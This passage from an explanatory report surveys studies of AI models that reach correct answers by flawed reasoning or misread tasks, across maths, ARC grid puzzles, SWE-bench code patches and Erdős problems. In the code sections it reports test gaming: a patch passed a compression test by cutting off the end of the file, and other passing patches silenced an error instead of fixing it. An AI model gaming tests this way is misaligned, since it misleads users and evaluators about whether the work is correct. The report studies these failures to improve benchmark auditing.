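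There may have been more than one misreading among the 154. Yeadon and colleagues count false claims about the problem as errors, and their instructions to annotators give the example of a solver who writes that a body falls from a height of 2R when the question says R. But they did not count such errors separately, so some of the 22 harmless errors may also have been misreadings. Leaving out multiple-choice questions could also have lowered the number.

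### Questions with few possible answers

Misreadings should be more likely to end in a correct answer on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, but few studies have measured this directly. The medical paper *Gazal-R1* names its multiple-choice training questions as a weakness and quotes figures from other studies on how often reasoning and answers don't match, but it does not measure a rate for its own model.

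Blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. If a model misreads one question in ten, guesses on those, and gets 90 per cent of the rest right, about 3 per cent of its correct answers come from misread questions. The share could be much higher if the correct and mistaken readings often lead to the same answer. For example, a model that overlooks a patient's pregnancy will still choose the right drug whenever the usual treatment is also the right one in pregnancy, and adding more drugs to the list of options would not change that.

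In Advani's results, averaged over the three models, 51.4 per cent of correct answers on the multiple-choice science questions had flawed reasoning, compared with 55.4 per cent on the word problems and 67.9 per cent on HotpotQA. The task with the fewest possible answers had the lowest rate. Because the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how many facts a model has to recall, this doesn't refute the idea that formats with few possible answers hide errors. But the number of options is a poor guide to the rate of flawed reasoning when tasks differ this much.

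For yes/no questions, the closest evidence comes from a study of prediction-market questions. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) gave four models 1,300 of these questions about events that had already happened and asked what the models remembered. An answer scored 0 if the outcome was wrong, 1 if the outcome and the supporting facts were right, and 0.5 if the outcome was right but the facts contained clear errors. In their example, a model correctly answers that Anna Sawai won an award at the 76th Emmys but gives the date as 22 September instead of 15 September.

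Bhaskara and colleagues do not report how many answers scored 0.5, but their averages limit the number. Where a model recalled an outcome, the average score was about 0.91, so at most about 19 per cent of these answers can have been correct but based on wrong facts, even if no recalled outcome was wrong. The true share of factual errors could be higher, because the automatic fact-checker was told to give the benefit of the doubt. It was also told to ignore dates that were off by only a few days, so the Emmy answer should have received full marks.

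None of this counts misreadings. A model that gets the date of a ceremony wrong has still answered the question about that ceremony. It would have misread the question if it had answered about a different year's ceremony or a different award, and a simple "yes" would often still be correct. Guesses can also be right more often than the two options suggest. The spread of outcomes that Bhaskara and colleagues report implies that about 70 per cent of the markets ended the same way, so a model could be right that often by ignoring the questions and always giving the more common answer.

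### Why the rates differ so widely

The main results range from about 1 per cent to 69 per cent.

| Models and questions | What counted as flawed | Who judged | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva on MATH | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | Its developers | about 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on competition maths | Any step that does not follow | Graduate students | 50.4% |
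| Three small models on word problems, HotpotQA and ARC | Average step score below 0.8 | Language models | 50–69% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics | Any false claim | Physicists, language models and the lead author | 15.6% |
| The same physics solutions | No valid argument for the answer | The research team | 1.3% |

The standard for judging solutions probably affects the reported rate most. In the physics study, counting only solutions with no valid argument for the answer, instead of all those with any false claim, cuts the rate by a factor of twelve for the same models, questions and solutions. Guo and colleagues applied the standard of a proof, which is stricter than either because it also fails solutions for what they leave out. That fits their purpose, but the difference between their 50 per cent and the 15.6 per cent doesn't show that competition maths produces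 three times as many errors.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check correct answers on three maths benchmarks and found that the flawed share rose with difficulty, as it did for Minerva. Sampling up to 256 solutions and selecting the best with a reward model did not remove the problem. But difficulty cannot explain the gap between the competition maths and the physics. The physics answers had the lower flawed share, even though the models got only 65 per cent of the physics questions right, against 80 per cent in the maths study.

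A model's size and general ability do not reliably predict its rate of flawed successes. Wang and colleagues found a lower rate for a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters than for a general model with 70 billion, mainly because the larger model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Among Advani's three models, Qwen had the highest rate despite being relatively strong. Advani suggests that its longer reasoning gave it more chances to make a mistake. A model that shows more of its working can therefore look worse on this measure.

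Automatic grading adds another source of variation, because the measured rate depends on which model does the grading. When Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to find errors in the physics solutions without giving them the correct answers, the share flagged ranged from 23.2 to 94.5 per cent, depending on the model. The share was 45.1 per cent according to the final labels. Advani's study used other models as judges, with other instructions, so this does not show that its figure of 50–69 per cent is too high. But humans need to check a sample before anyone treats such a figure as a property of the model that wrote the answers.

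### How many of the errors were misreadings

None of these studies gives a separate count of misreadings among correct answers. Guo and colleagues list five types of error and Advani lists four, but neither list includes misreading the question. Wang and colleagues divide it between two categories. They class misinterpreting the problem as a "conceptual error", along with misunderstanding a theorem, and adding a condition that the problem doesn't contain as a "logical error", along with contradictions and unjustified assumptions. They give examples of each category but not the number of cases.

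Yeadon and colleagues tried to record the type of error in a pilot study with six annotators. Two of the types accounted for 74.5 per cent of the 98 judgements, so recording the type did little to distinguish the errors, and the team dropped it.

Minerva's developers classed an error as a misreading if the solution could be part of a sound solution to a different problem, which is close to the definition used here. They found 22 such cases among 201 errors, or about 11 per cent. In one, the question asked for a father's age and the model gave his son's. However, all 201 errors came from questions that a smaller version of Minerva had answered wrongly and a larger one had answered correctly, so the 11 per cent doesn't measure how often misreading produces correct answers.

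In Wang and colleagues' example of a conceptual error, the misread problem has the same answer as the original. The problem, from the MATH dataset, defines the superfactorial of n as a tower of exponents in which n! appears n! times, and asks for the last digit of the superfactorial of 4. Since 4! is 24, the tower should contain 24 copies of 24. Qwen2.5-Math-7B misread the definition and used a tower of only a few 24s. Its answer was still correct, because 24 raised to any positive even power ends in 6, and so does every tower of two or more 24s. Asking for the last two digits would not have exposed the mistake either, because they are 76 for all of these towers.

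## How often it happens in grid puzzles and code

The conditions of a maths question are written out, so a reader can usually check whether the model followed them. In a grid puzzle, the solver must infer the rule from a few examples, and several rules may fit. In a software task, the solver works from a bug report, which is often loosely worded, and the fix counts if it passes hidden tests. In both fields a solver can get full marks by following an unintended rule, and it is often hard to tell whether that rule breaks the specification.

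### Grid puzzles that allow more than one rule

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to test humanlike abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. ConceptARC, a simpler set of the same kind published in 2023, has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks.

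In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave these tasks to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, asking for both the output grid and the rule in words. In the text version, a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. The team sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule captures the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

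The model stated the rule in its answer, not in its reasoning trace. The rule matched the model's own grid in 92 to 98 per cent of the text tasks that the team could assess, so it is a reasonable guide to how the model reached the grid, although, like a trace, it doesn't prove this.

One of the puzzles shows a line of coloured cells, and the answer is a single cell in the colour of the middle one. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This has nothing to do with the middle, but it fits the examples and gave the correct grid. Gemini's rule was very similar and also gave the correct grid. Three made-up lines show how the two rules can agree or differ:

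| Line of cells | Middle colour (intended) | Second smallest of the rarest digits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 5 3 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 2 4 | 2 | 4 |

In the top line, 5 is the only digit that occurs once. In the next line, all three digits occur once, and the second smallest happens to be in the middle. Only the last line distinguishes between the rules. ConceptARC requires an exact match, but when the output is a single cell, this is nearly as coarse a test as a multiple-choice question.

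The table gives results for the text version, where each model could use Python and a medium amount of reasoning. The human answers come from people the designers of ConceptARC recruited online.

| Solver | Tasks with a correct grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
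| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Humans | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns give shares of the correct grids. About 27 per cent of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came from an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for humans.

The human figure is the least certain because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those rules out raises the human share to about 9 per cent. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the share would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. The humans also worked from pictures, so they had no digits to sort. Beger and colleagues did not test whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as text.

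The classification seems fairly reliable. Four annotators independently labelled 192 rules, and pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 84.8 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.70, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, without Python. The overall rates barely changed, but the model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs on only 54 to 56 per cent of the tasks. A rate of 27 per cent therefore describes a model's results across many puzzles, and doesn't mean that it misses the intended rule on the same quarter of them each time.

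### Whether an unintended rule is a misreading

One could object that the examples are the specification, so any rule that fits them all is a fair reading. Beger and colleagues largely accept this. They do not regard unintended rules as incorrect, only as a mismatch with the humanlike abstractions the benchmark was built to test. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of wrong answers on ARC in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They searched for short programs that reproduce people's wrong grids. Some of these programs fitted every example and differed from the official rule only on the test grid. The team calls these programs arguably just as valid, but they accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the human errors that the team could reproduce.

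Whether a solver has misread a puzzle depends on whether the benchmark's conventions are part of its specification. Chollet built ARC on knowledge he expected all people to share, such as objects, counting and basic geometry, and on a preference for simple rules. Under those conventions the digits are arbitrary labels, so a solver who sorts them has misread the puzzle. If the solver doesn't know the conventions, its rule is a legitimate reading of what it saw, as with the agent that worked on the Erdős problems without the website's definitions.

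Only the incorrect rules contradict the examples, and so break the specification without any appeal to conventions. The models used such rules for 6 to 9 per cent of their correct grids, and humans for about 4 per cent of theirs (5 per cent of those with a classifiable rule). By this count the models are still worse than people, but the gap is far smaller than 27 against 7. Some of these cases may not be misreadings either, since a solver can study every example carefully and still fail to find a rule that fits.

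Unintended rules matter even if they are legitimate, because they make the score a poor predictor of success on the next puzzle. The published percentages imply that o3 gave an intended rule on 275 of the 480 tasks and got 264 of those grids right (96 per cent). It gave an unintended rule on 137 tasks and got 76 right (55 per cent). With an incorrect rule it got 23 of 65 right. If unintended rules count as misreadings, c is about 0.96 and a is about 0.55 in the misread-share formula. Gemini's figures are almost the same, at 95 and 54 per cent. An unintended rule therefore fails on the test grid only about half the time. Harder puzzles probably produce more unintended rules, so difficulty may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

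When the puzzles were shown as images instead of digits, the grid score understated, rather than overstated, how well the models understood the rules. The share of correct grids fell to 29.2 per cent for o3, 6.9 per cent for Claude and 5.8 per cent for Gemini, but the models stated the intended rule on 40.0, 14.4 and 23.5 per cent of the tasks respectively. They often understood the puzzle but misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

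All three models are now out of date. Beger and colleagues did not repeat the rule study on newer ones, but they ran a smaller test on GPT-5.2, which has itself since been replaced. They swapped the ten digits for symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves the puzzles unchanged. Over two runs, GPT-5.2 solved 77 and 81 per cent of the public ARC evaluation puzzles with digits, but only 63 and 67 per cent with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, its score fell from about 23 per cent to between 13 and 17 per cent. Some of its success therefore depended on the familiar digits. The team did not classify the rules in this test, so GPT-5.2 may have been sorting and comparing colour codes, or it may just have had trouble keeping track of a grid of punctuation marks.

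### How a patch can pass without doing what the issue asked

SWE-bench is the best-known test of whether AI can repair real software. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The model receives an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before the fix. It then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The verifier runs tests that the project's developers changed or added when they fixed the issue. Some of these tests must go from failing to passing, and others must keep passing. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after hiring 93 developers to screen out unfair tasks.

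The model does not see the tests, and the tests cover only the behaviour the developers thought to check. A patch can pass them and still behave wrongly in every other case. Researchers in semantic parsing, who build systems that turn questions into database queries, see the same problem when a wrong query happens to return the right answer.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary. The developers corrected the check so that it could distinguish real coordinates from imaginary ones. An AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both patches remove the false error and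 pass the tests, but the AI patch also makes SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates when evaluation is off.

The AI tool's patch silences the error, but the user wanted the error to appear only when justified. The tool may have misread the issue, or it may have understood the issue and misdiagnosed the bug. The patch looks the same in either case, and nearly all the evidence from code is ambiguous in this way.

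### What the passing patches got wrong

Wang, Pradel and Liu studied the passing patches of three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's full set of developer tests, whereas the benchmark runs only the test files the developers changed for that issue. On average, 7.8 per cent of the passing patches failed the full set. These failures are defects by the developers' own standard, but many may not come from misreading the issue, because a patch can fix the issue and still break other code.

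They then compared each patch with the human one by having a language model write tests designed to pass under one patch and fail under the other. These tests distinguished 29.6 per cent of the passing patches from the human versions. The authors examined 77 of these divergent patches by hand. The most common pattern, at 46.8 per cent, was a similar implementation that differed in some details. In another 27.3 per cent, the AI patch changed more behaviour than the human one.

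A patch can differ from the human patch and still be correct, because the developers made choices that the issue never mentioned. Wang, Pradel and Liu judged 22 of the 77 patches in the sample (28.6 per cent) to be certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches are wrong, and that the tools' scores were just over six percentage points too high.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of coding benchmarks, reports that most of the other divergent patches could not be judged either way. Wang, Pradel and Liu had the issue, the code, the tests and the human fix to work from, so the most likely reason is that the issues were too vague. They also call for benchmarks with better-specified issues. Vague issues therefore seem to explain more of the differences than clear errors do.

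### Newer models and stricter checks

Yao and colleagues tried to separate weak tests from vague instructions. In their method, one AI agent breaks the task description into individual requirements and writes tests for any that a patch may violate. A new test counts only if the reference solution passes it. A second agent then rejects tests for behaviour that the description does not require. When a requirement is only implied, the method can attribute the problem to the description and leave the patch's pass in place. In one task, the reference solution accepted file names containing a colon, but the description did not make clear that this was necessary.

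They applied this to 4,487 passing attempts by recent versions of Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini on five benchmarks, and found that 34.4 per cent broke a requirement of the task. The rate was 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2 per cent on the harder SWE-bench Pro and 43.5 per cent on DeepSWE, whose creators had written its tests from scratch to avoid such gaps. Longer tasks have more requirements to miss, which may explain part of the difference. Memorization may also lower the rate on SWE-bench Verified, since models have seen some of its solutions in training.

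The faults range from oversights to gaming. One patch handled assignments to part of a list correctly except when the list was assigned to itself, a case the model had missed. Another passed a test for smaller compressed files by cutting off the end of the file, which ruined it. Neither fault necessarily came from misreading the task. Leaving out a stated requirement is closer to the definition of a misreading, but Yao and colleagues do not count such cases separately.

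Their results also show that vague instructions can easily inflate an error rate. A version of the method that needed less computation ran the accepted tests on every attempt at the same task, without judging each failure individually. On the three benchmarks where they tried it, this version rejected 64 per cent of the passing attempts, compared with 43 per cent for the full method. They attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified task descriptions.

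Tests also decide which attempts become training data. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined patches that a team had used to train an open coding model because the patches passed their tests. Of 873 patches that were not identical to the reference fix, 60.7 per cent behaved differently from it on at least one input, and 19.4 per cent did so on a case that the issue described. A language model reviewed this 19.4 per cent and judged about a third of them to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9 per cent of the 873. That figure ranges from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent depending on which model reviews are counted. In two other public training sets, Rajan found 5.4 and 2.3 per cent.

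Most of the remaining differences were harmless, such as output in a different order or format. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A check that treated the reference as the specification would have counted these patches as errors.

Rajan's clearest case of a reward for the wrong problem involves two tasks in which the developers had fixed the issue and made unrelated changes at the same time. The tests covered only the unrelated changes, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the full reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, investigated whether such rewards make a model worse by training small models on weak and strengthened tests for the same programming tasks.

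Audits of DeepSWE by Rajan and by Yao and colleagues found very different error rates. Rajan found that 542 of 1,344 passing patches (40 per cent) gave a different result from the reference on a stated requirement, close to the 43.5 per cent that Yao and colleagues rejected. But Rajan then had several model reviewers decide which differences were real errors, and only 12 patches (0.9 per cent) remained. The two audits used different models and attempts, and Rajan describes the 0.9 per cent as a lower bound, but most of the gap probably comes from the rule for deciding when a difference is a mistake. Language models made those decisions in both audits, so a sample labelled by experienced developers would be more useful than another automatic count.

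### What maintainers accept

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects, who decide which changes are merged, to review 296 AI patches. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests, and they came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether an AI or a human had written each patch. They approved only 68 per cent of the human patches. METR used this figure to correct for the maintainers' strictness and concluded that roughly half of the passing AI patches would not be merged.

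Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to resolve the issue, broke other code, or was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first reason could involve a misreading, and it also covers ordinary bugs, so the rejection of half the patches does not show that half solved the wrong problem. The AI models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would, and METR does not claim that they are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard.

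The studies of code give such different rates because they ask different things of a passing patch:

| Patches | What counted as a fault | Who or what judged | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI tools, SWE-bench Verified | Fails the full developer tests | Developers' tests | 7.8% |
| The same | Behaves differently from the human patch | Generated tests | 29.6% |
| The same | Incorrect | Researchers, from a sample | about 11% |
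| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | Breaks a requirement of the issue | Generated tests and language models | 7.6% |
| Recent models, five benchmarks | Breaks a requirement of the task | Generated tests and language models | 34.4% |
| Training data for an open coding model | Wrong on a case the issue describes | Generated tests and a language model | 6.9% |
| Five models, SWE-bench Verified | Not fit to merge | Maintainers | about half |

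None of these rows measures the rate of misreading. For SWE-bench Verified, estimates of outright error are around 10 per cent, and successes that came from misreading the task are presumably some fraction of that.

### The present standing of SWE-bench Verified

Developers no longer treat SWE-bench Verified as a reliable measure of the best models. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. The tests typically required a detail that the issue didn't mention, such as a particular function name. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. A model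 that has memorised the fix can supply details missing from the issue.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Most of these have tests that are too strict or descriptions that leave out requirements. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while a review led by AI agents found this in 4.1 per cent. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should be published without an audit trail, including the hidden requirements its tests assume and a second score on the tasks that survive checking.

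Overly strict tests are common in training data too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that 1,091 of 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a public training set, have tests that may reject a correct patch. If these tests reject faithful patches more often than misread ones, then by the odds formula misread successes make up a larger share of the patches that pass.

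## When the task itself is flawed or ambiguous

In software, a vague issue report often makes it impossible to tell a misreading from a reasonable guess. Research mathematics provides a cleaner test of whether the task is at fault, because experts can establish that a proof is valid and, if it answers the wrong question, can usually trace where the question went wrong.

The largest such test uses the conjectures of Paul Erdős, which are scattered across decades of papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website since 2023. In early 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems, of which 483 were solved. "Open" there means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

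### Fifty valid solutions to unintended problems

In the first days of December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia checks its own proofs with a verifier that works in ordinary language, and 212 responses came back as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded them. Most of the graders were not specialists in the relevant area and aimed for speed, so some of their judgements may be wrong. They cut the list to 27 candidates, which specialists examined closely. Twelve responses were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The other 200 divided as follows:

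| Result | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for a version Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 valid solutions, 79 per cent solved an unintended problem. The other 13 were modest results. In five cases Aletheia found that the answer had already been published, and in three more it produced a solution that the team later found in the literature. The remaining five were new, but three of them settled only part of a problem. The team's experts judged that none of the five would merit a research paper on its own.

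Feng and colleagues describe the causes of the 50 mismatches but do not say how many mismatches each cause produced. Most often, Aletheia lacked the website's definition of an ambiguous term such as "convolution". The additive convolution of two functions at 6 combines their values at pairs of positive integers that add up to 6, while the Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, so a theorem about one need not hold for the other. In other cases, the website had introduced an error or omission when copying the problem, or Erdős had made one in the original. These flaws often made the problem trivial.

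Most of the 50 are therefore not misreadings. This is the best evidence that the task is at fault, but without a count of the causes, the size of the exception is unknown.

### A condition missing from Erdős's own paper

Erdős-75 has a flaw that is hard to notice. The problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of the pairs. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The problem asks for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, whose large finite parts nevertheless contain many points with no lines between them. For every ε above 0, any part with n points must contain more than n^(1−ε) such points once n is large enough.

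Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite part that needs k colours, for k of at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A part with n points therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. The most common colour covers at least an average share of the points, and no line joins two points of the same colour. For 65,536 points the limit is seven colours, so at least 9,363 points share one. The number of colours grows so slowly with n that the number of points sharing the most common colour eventually exceeds n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0.

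The proof is correct and the problem it solves is not trivial. But Erdős had also meant the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. He included that condition in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and in one of two papers from 1995, but left it out of the other 1995 paper, from which the website accurately copied the problem. A second DeepMind model proved a stronger version of the flawed problem, in which the unconnected points must make up a fixed fraction of the part. The graph in that proof has more than ℵ₁ points, so the missing condition rules it out. Feng and colleagues learned of the flaw only when they consulted outside experts, after confirming that the proofs worked.

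### Two days between the wrong problem and the right one

Erdős-728 is so easy when read literally that the flaw is visible. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of problems written in the proof language Lean, shows the statement before and after correction. The early version required a and b to be larger than εn, and the gap to be larger than C log n, for any positive ε and C.

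If ε is less than 1, a and b can both equal n. The gap is then n, and the condition requires n! × n! to divide itself, which it always does. Since n eventually exceeds any multiple of log n, this solves the literal problem for every such ε without any number theory. The corrected version considers only small ε and adds an upper limit on the gap, which must lie between C log n and C′ log n for any C′ above C. When C′ is small, a gap of n is too large to qualify.

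*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes one such case. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a machine-checked proof, which the AI system Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem statement on the website was vague, so it was unclear whether the proof settled the version Erdős had meant. Participants in the site's forum agreed on an intended version and classed the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It could, and Aristotle finished the formal proof on 6 January. This became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by AI without human help. The system could already solve the intended problem, or very nearly, but the vague wording delayed the solution.

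### Why hard problems select for the wrong reading

By the odds formula, most accepted answers come from unintended readings when the intended problem is nearly impossible and the unintended one is easy. Suppose, for illustration, that Aletheia worked on an unintended version of 100 of the 700 problems. Half of those attempts would then have produced a valid solution, compared with 13 of the other 600, or about 2 per cent.

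Lists of open problems make this worse, because a problem leaves the list when someone solves it as Erdős meant it, and mathematicians who know the field tend to overlook a missing condition. They may never have seriously considered the easier problem that the text accidentally states. An agent that takes the text literally and works through the whole list will find such problems quickly.

The 79 per cent therefore describes one agent and one list in December 2025 and should not be taken as a current rate. Stronger models solve more of the intended problems, which lowers the unintended share. The problem statements have improved too. *Formal Conjectures* reports that errors found during formalisation regularly lead Bloom to clarify the wording on his site. For example, Erdős-978 originally asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain kind. After several attempts to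 formalise it, it now specifies which degrees the polynomial may have and excludes cases where a prime power divides every value.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker does not catch a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended problem, because it certifies only the formal statement. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) leaves checking for such a mismatch to a separate review.

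The gap between settling formal statements and resolving the problems they represent can be large. AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind agent, searched for proofs of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, traced the nine statements to seven problems and found that only four of these were unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, the agent had settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of another, and the third was ambiguous because it used the word "density", which has several meanings.

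*Formal Conjectures* gives the fullest account of how such mismatches arise. The collection held 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems, and its contributors had found and fixed 291 misstatements:

| Source of the error | Fixed cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source text | 140 (48%) | Leaving out a hypothesis that the text includes |
| Overlooking how Lean defines something | 103 (35%) | Requiring all coefficients of a polynomial to be odd, including the zeros above its highest power |
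| A convention the source text left unstated | 23 (8%) | Posing a question for every N when the author meant only large N |
| An error in repeating the original problem | 15 (5%) | Writing "equal to" where the original had "at most" |
| Lean's syntax | 9 (3%) | A bracket in the wrong place |
| A mathematical error in the source text | 1 (0.3%) | The missing upper limit in Erdős-728 |

Only 39 of the 291 errors (13 per cent) came from the informal text. The rest arose in translating it into Lean, so in formal mathematics the person or model that writes the Lean statement introduces more errors than the mathematician who posed the problem. All 291 are flaws in the task for a system that sees only the Lean statement. The counts cover only errors that somebody noticed. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection and inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, which makes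 an error that renders a problem trivial or false easier to find than one that changes its meaning slightly.

Most misstatements do not make a problem easier. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 that did not match their source, a count the auditors regard as a minimum. Seven were at least as hard as the intended problem, and four were impossible to prove. Only three weakened the claim, so that a proof could count as a success without establishing the intended result. Claude Opus 5 proved 68 of the 100 statements with the help of Lean tools. If all three weakened statements were among them, they would make up about 4 per cent of its successes. That share is small partly because faithful attempts often succeeded, since half of the statements were textbook results or simple checks on definitions and the rest were problems already solved. Among 100 open problems, where faithful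 attempts would succeed less often, a similar number of weakened statements could account for most of the early successes.

Formal work can expose flawed or misinterpreted problems. Feng and colleagues write that formal verification cannot help with them, which is right only in the sense that a checker does not certify that the formal statement is the intended one. A disproof of an easy special case, or a two-line proof of a famous conjecture, is a strong sign that the statement is wrong. Formalisation also lets a specialist check the interpretation by reviewing a few lines, without reading the proof.

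It helps if the formal statement exists before the solution does. When OpenAI announced its proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, the Lean version used the statement already in the DeepMind collection, with only technical changes. OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems in October 2026 was harder to assess. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The difficulty of that check varies widely. The statement of the best-known result, which concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for a mismatch.

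### A benchmark with vetted statements

The research organisation Epoch AI released a benchmark in September 2026 that tries to remove the ambiguity in advance. From the 652 problems then open on his site, Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solution he thought would merit a paper in a high-level journal. When a problem was not well posed and could be read as several questions, he picked the one closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest. Most of Aletheia's valid solutions went astray by answering an easier reading of the problem, which does not count under this benchmark.

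Fifty of the 68 Lean statements came from the DeepMind collection, and Bloom chose which version to use when the collection offered more than one. An automated pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. A program called Comparator then accepts a proof only if it establishes the identical statement, with every definition unchanged. This prevents a model from altering the question, but Comparator would not detect an error in the trusted statement itself.

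Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra's total rose to five. One result disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Another concerned Erdős-74, which asks whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even though every finite part becomes two-colourable once a very small number of lines is removed. The model proved that three colours always suffice if the number of lines that may be removed grows slowly enough. This is a substantial answer to the question Erdős asked, and it does not rely on a missing condition that makes the problem easy.

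Adamczewski and Bloom count all five as resolutions of the conjectures. If valid solutions still had a 79 per cent chance of addressing an unintended problem, the chance of five in a row addressing the intended one would be about 1 in 2,700. But five successes are too few to show that the problem has been eliminated. Even if 45 per cent of valid solutions addressed an unintended problem, such a run would still occur one time in twenty. The five successes also don't show whether the vetting or the stronger model explains the improvement. The problems are also famous, and many specialists had already examined their wording.

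Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That total includes work outside the benchmark's budget and rules, so it is not a score for any model.

### A test for assigning blame

To decide whether the model or the task is at fault, one can ask whether readers qualified to attempt the problem could have known the intended meaning from the same text. They should have everything the model had, including its instructions and any reference works it could consult. Hindsight can easily spoil this test, because the intended meaning looks obvious to anyone who has seen the answer. The readers should restate the problem in their own words before they see the answer or the model's solution.

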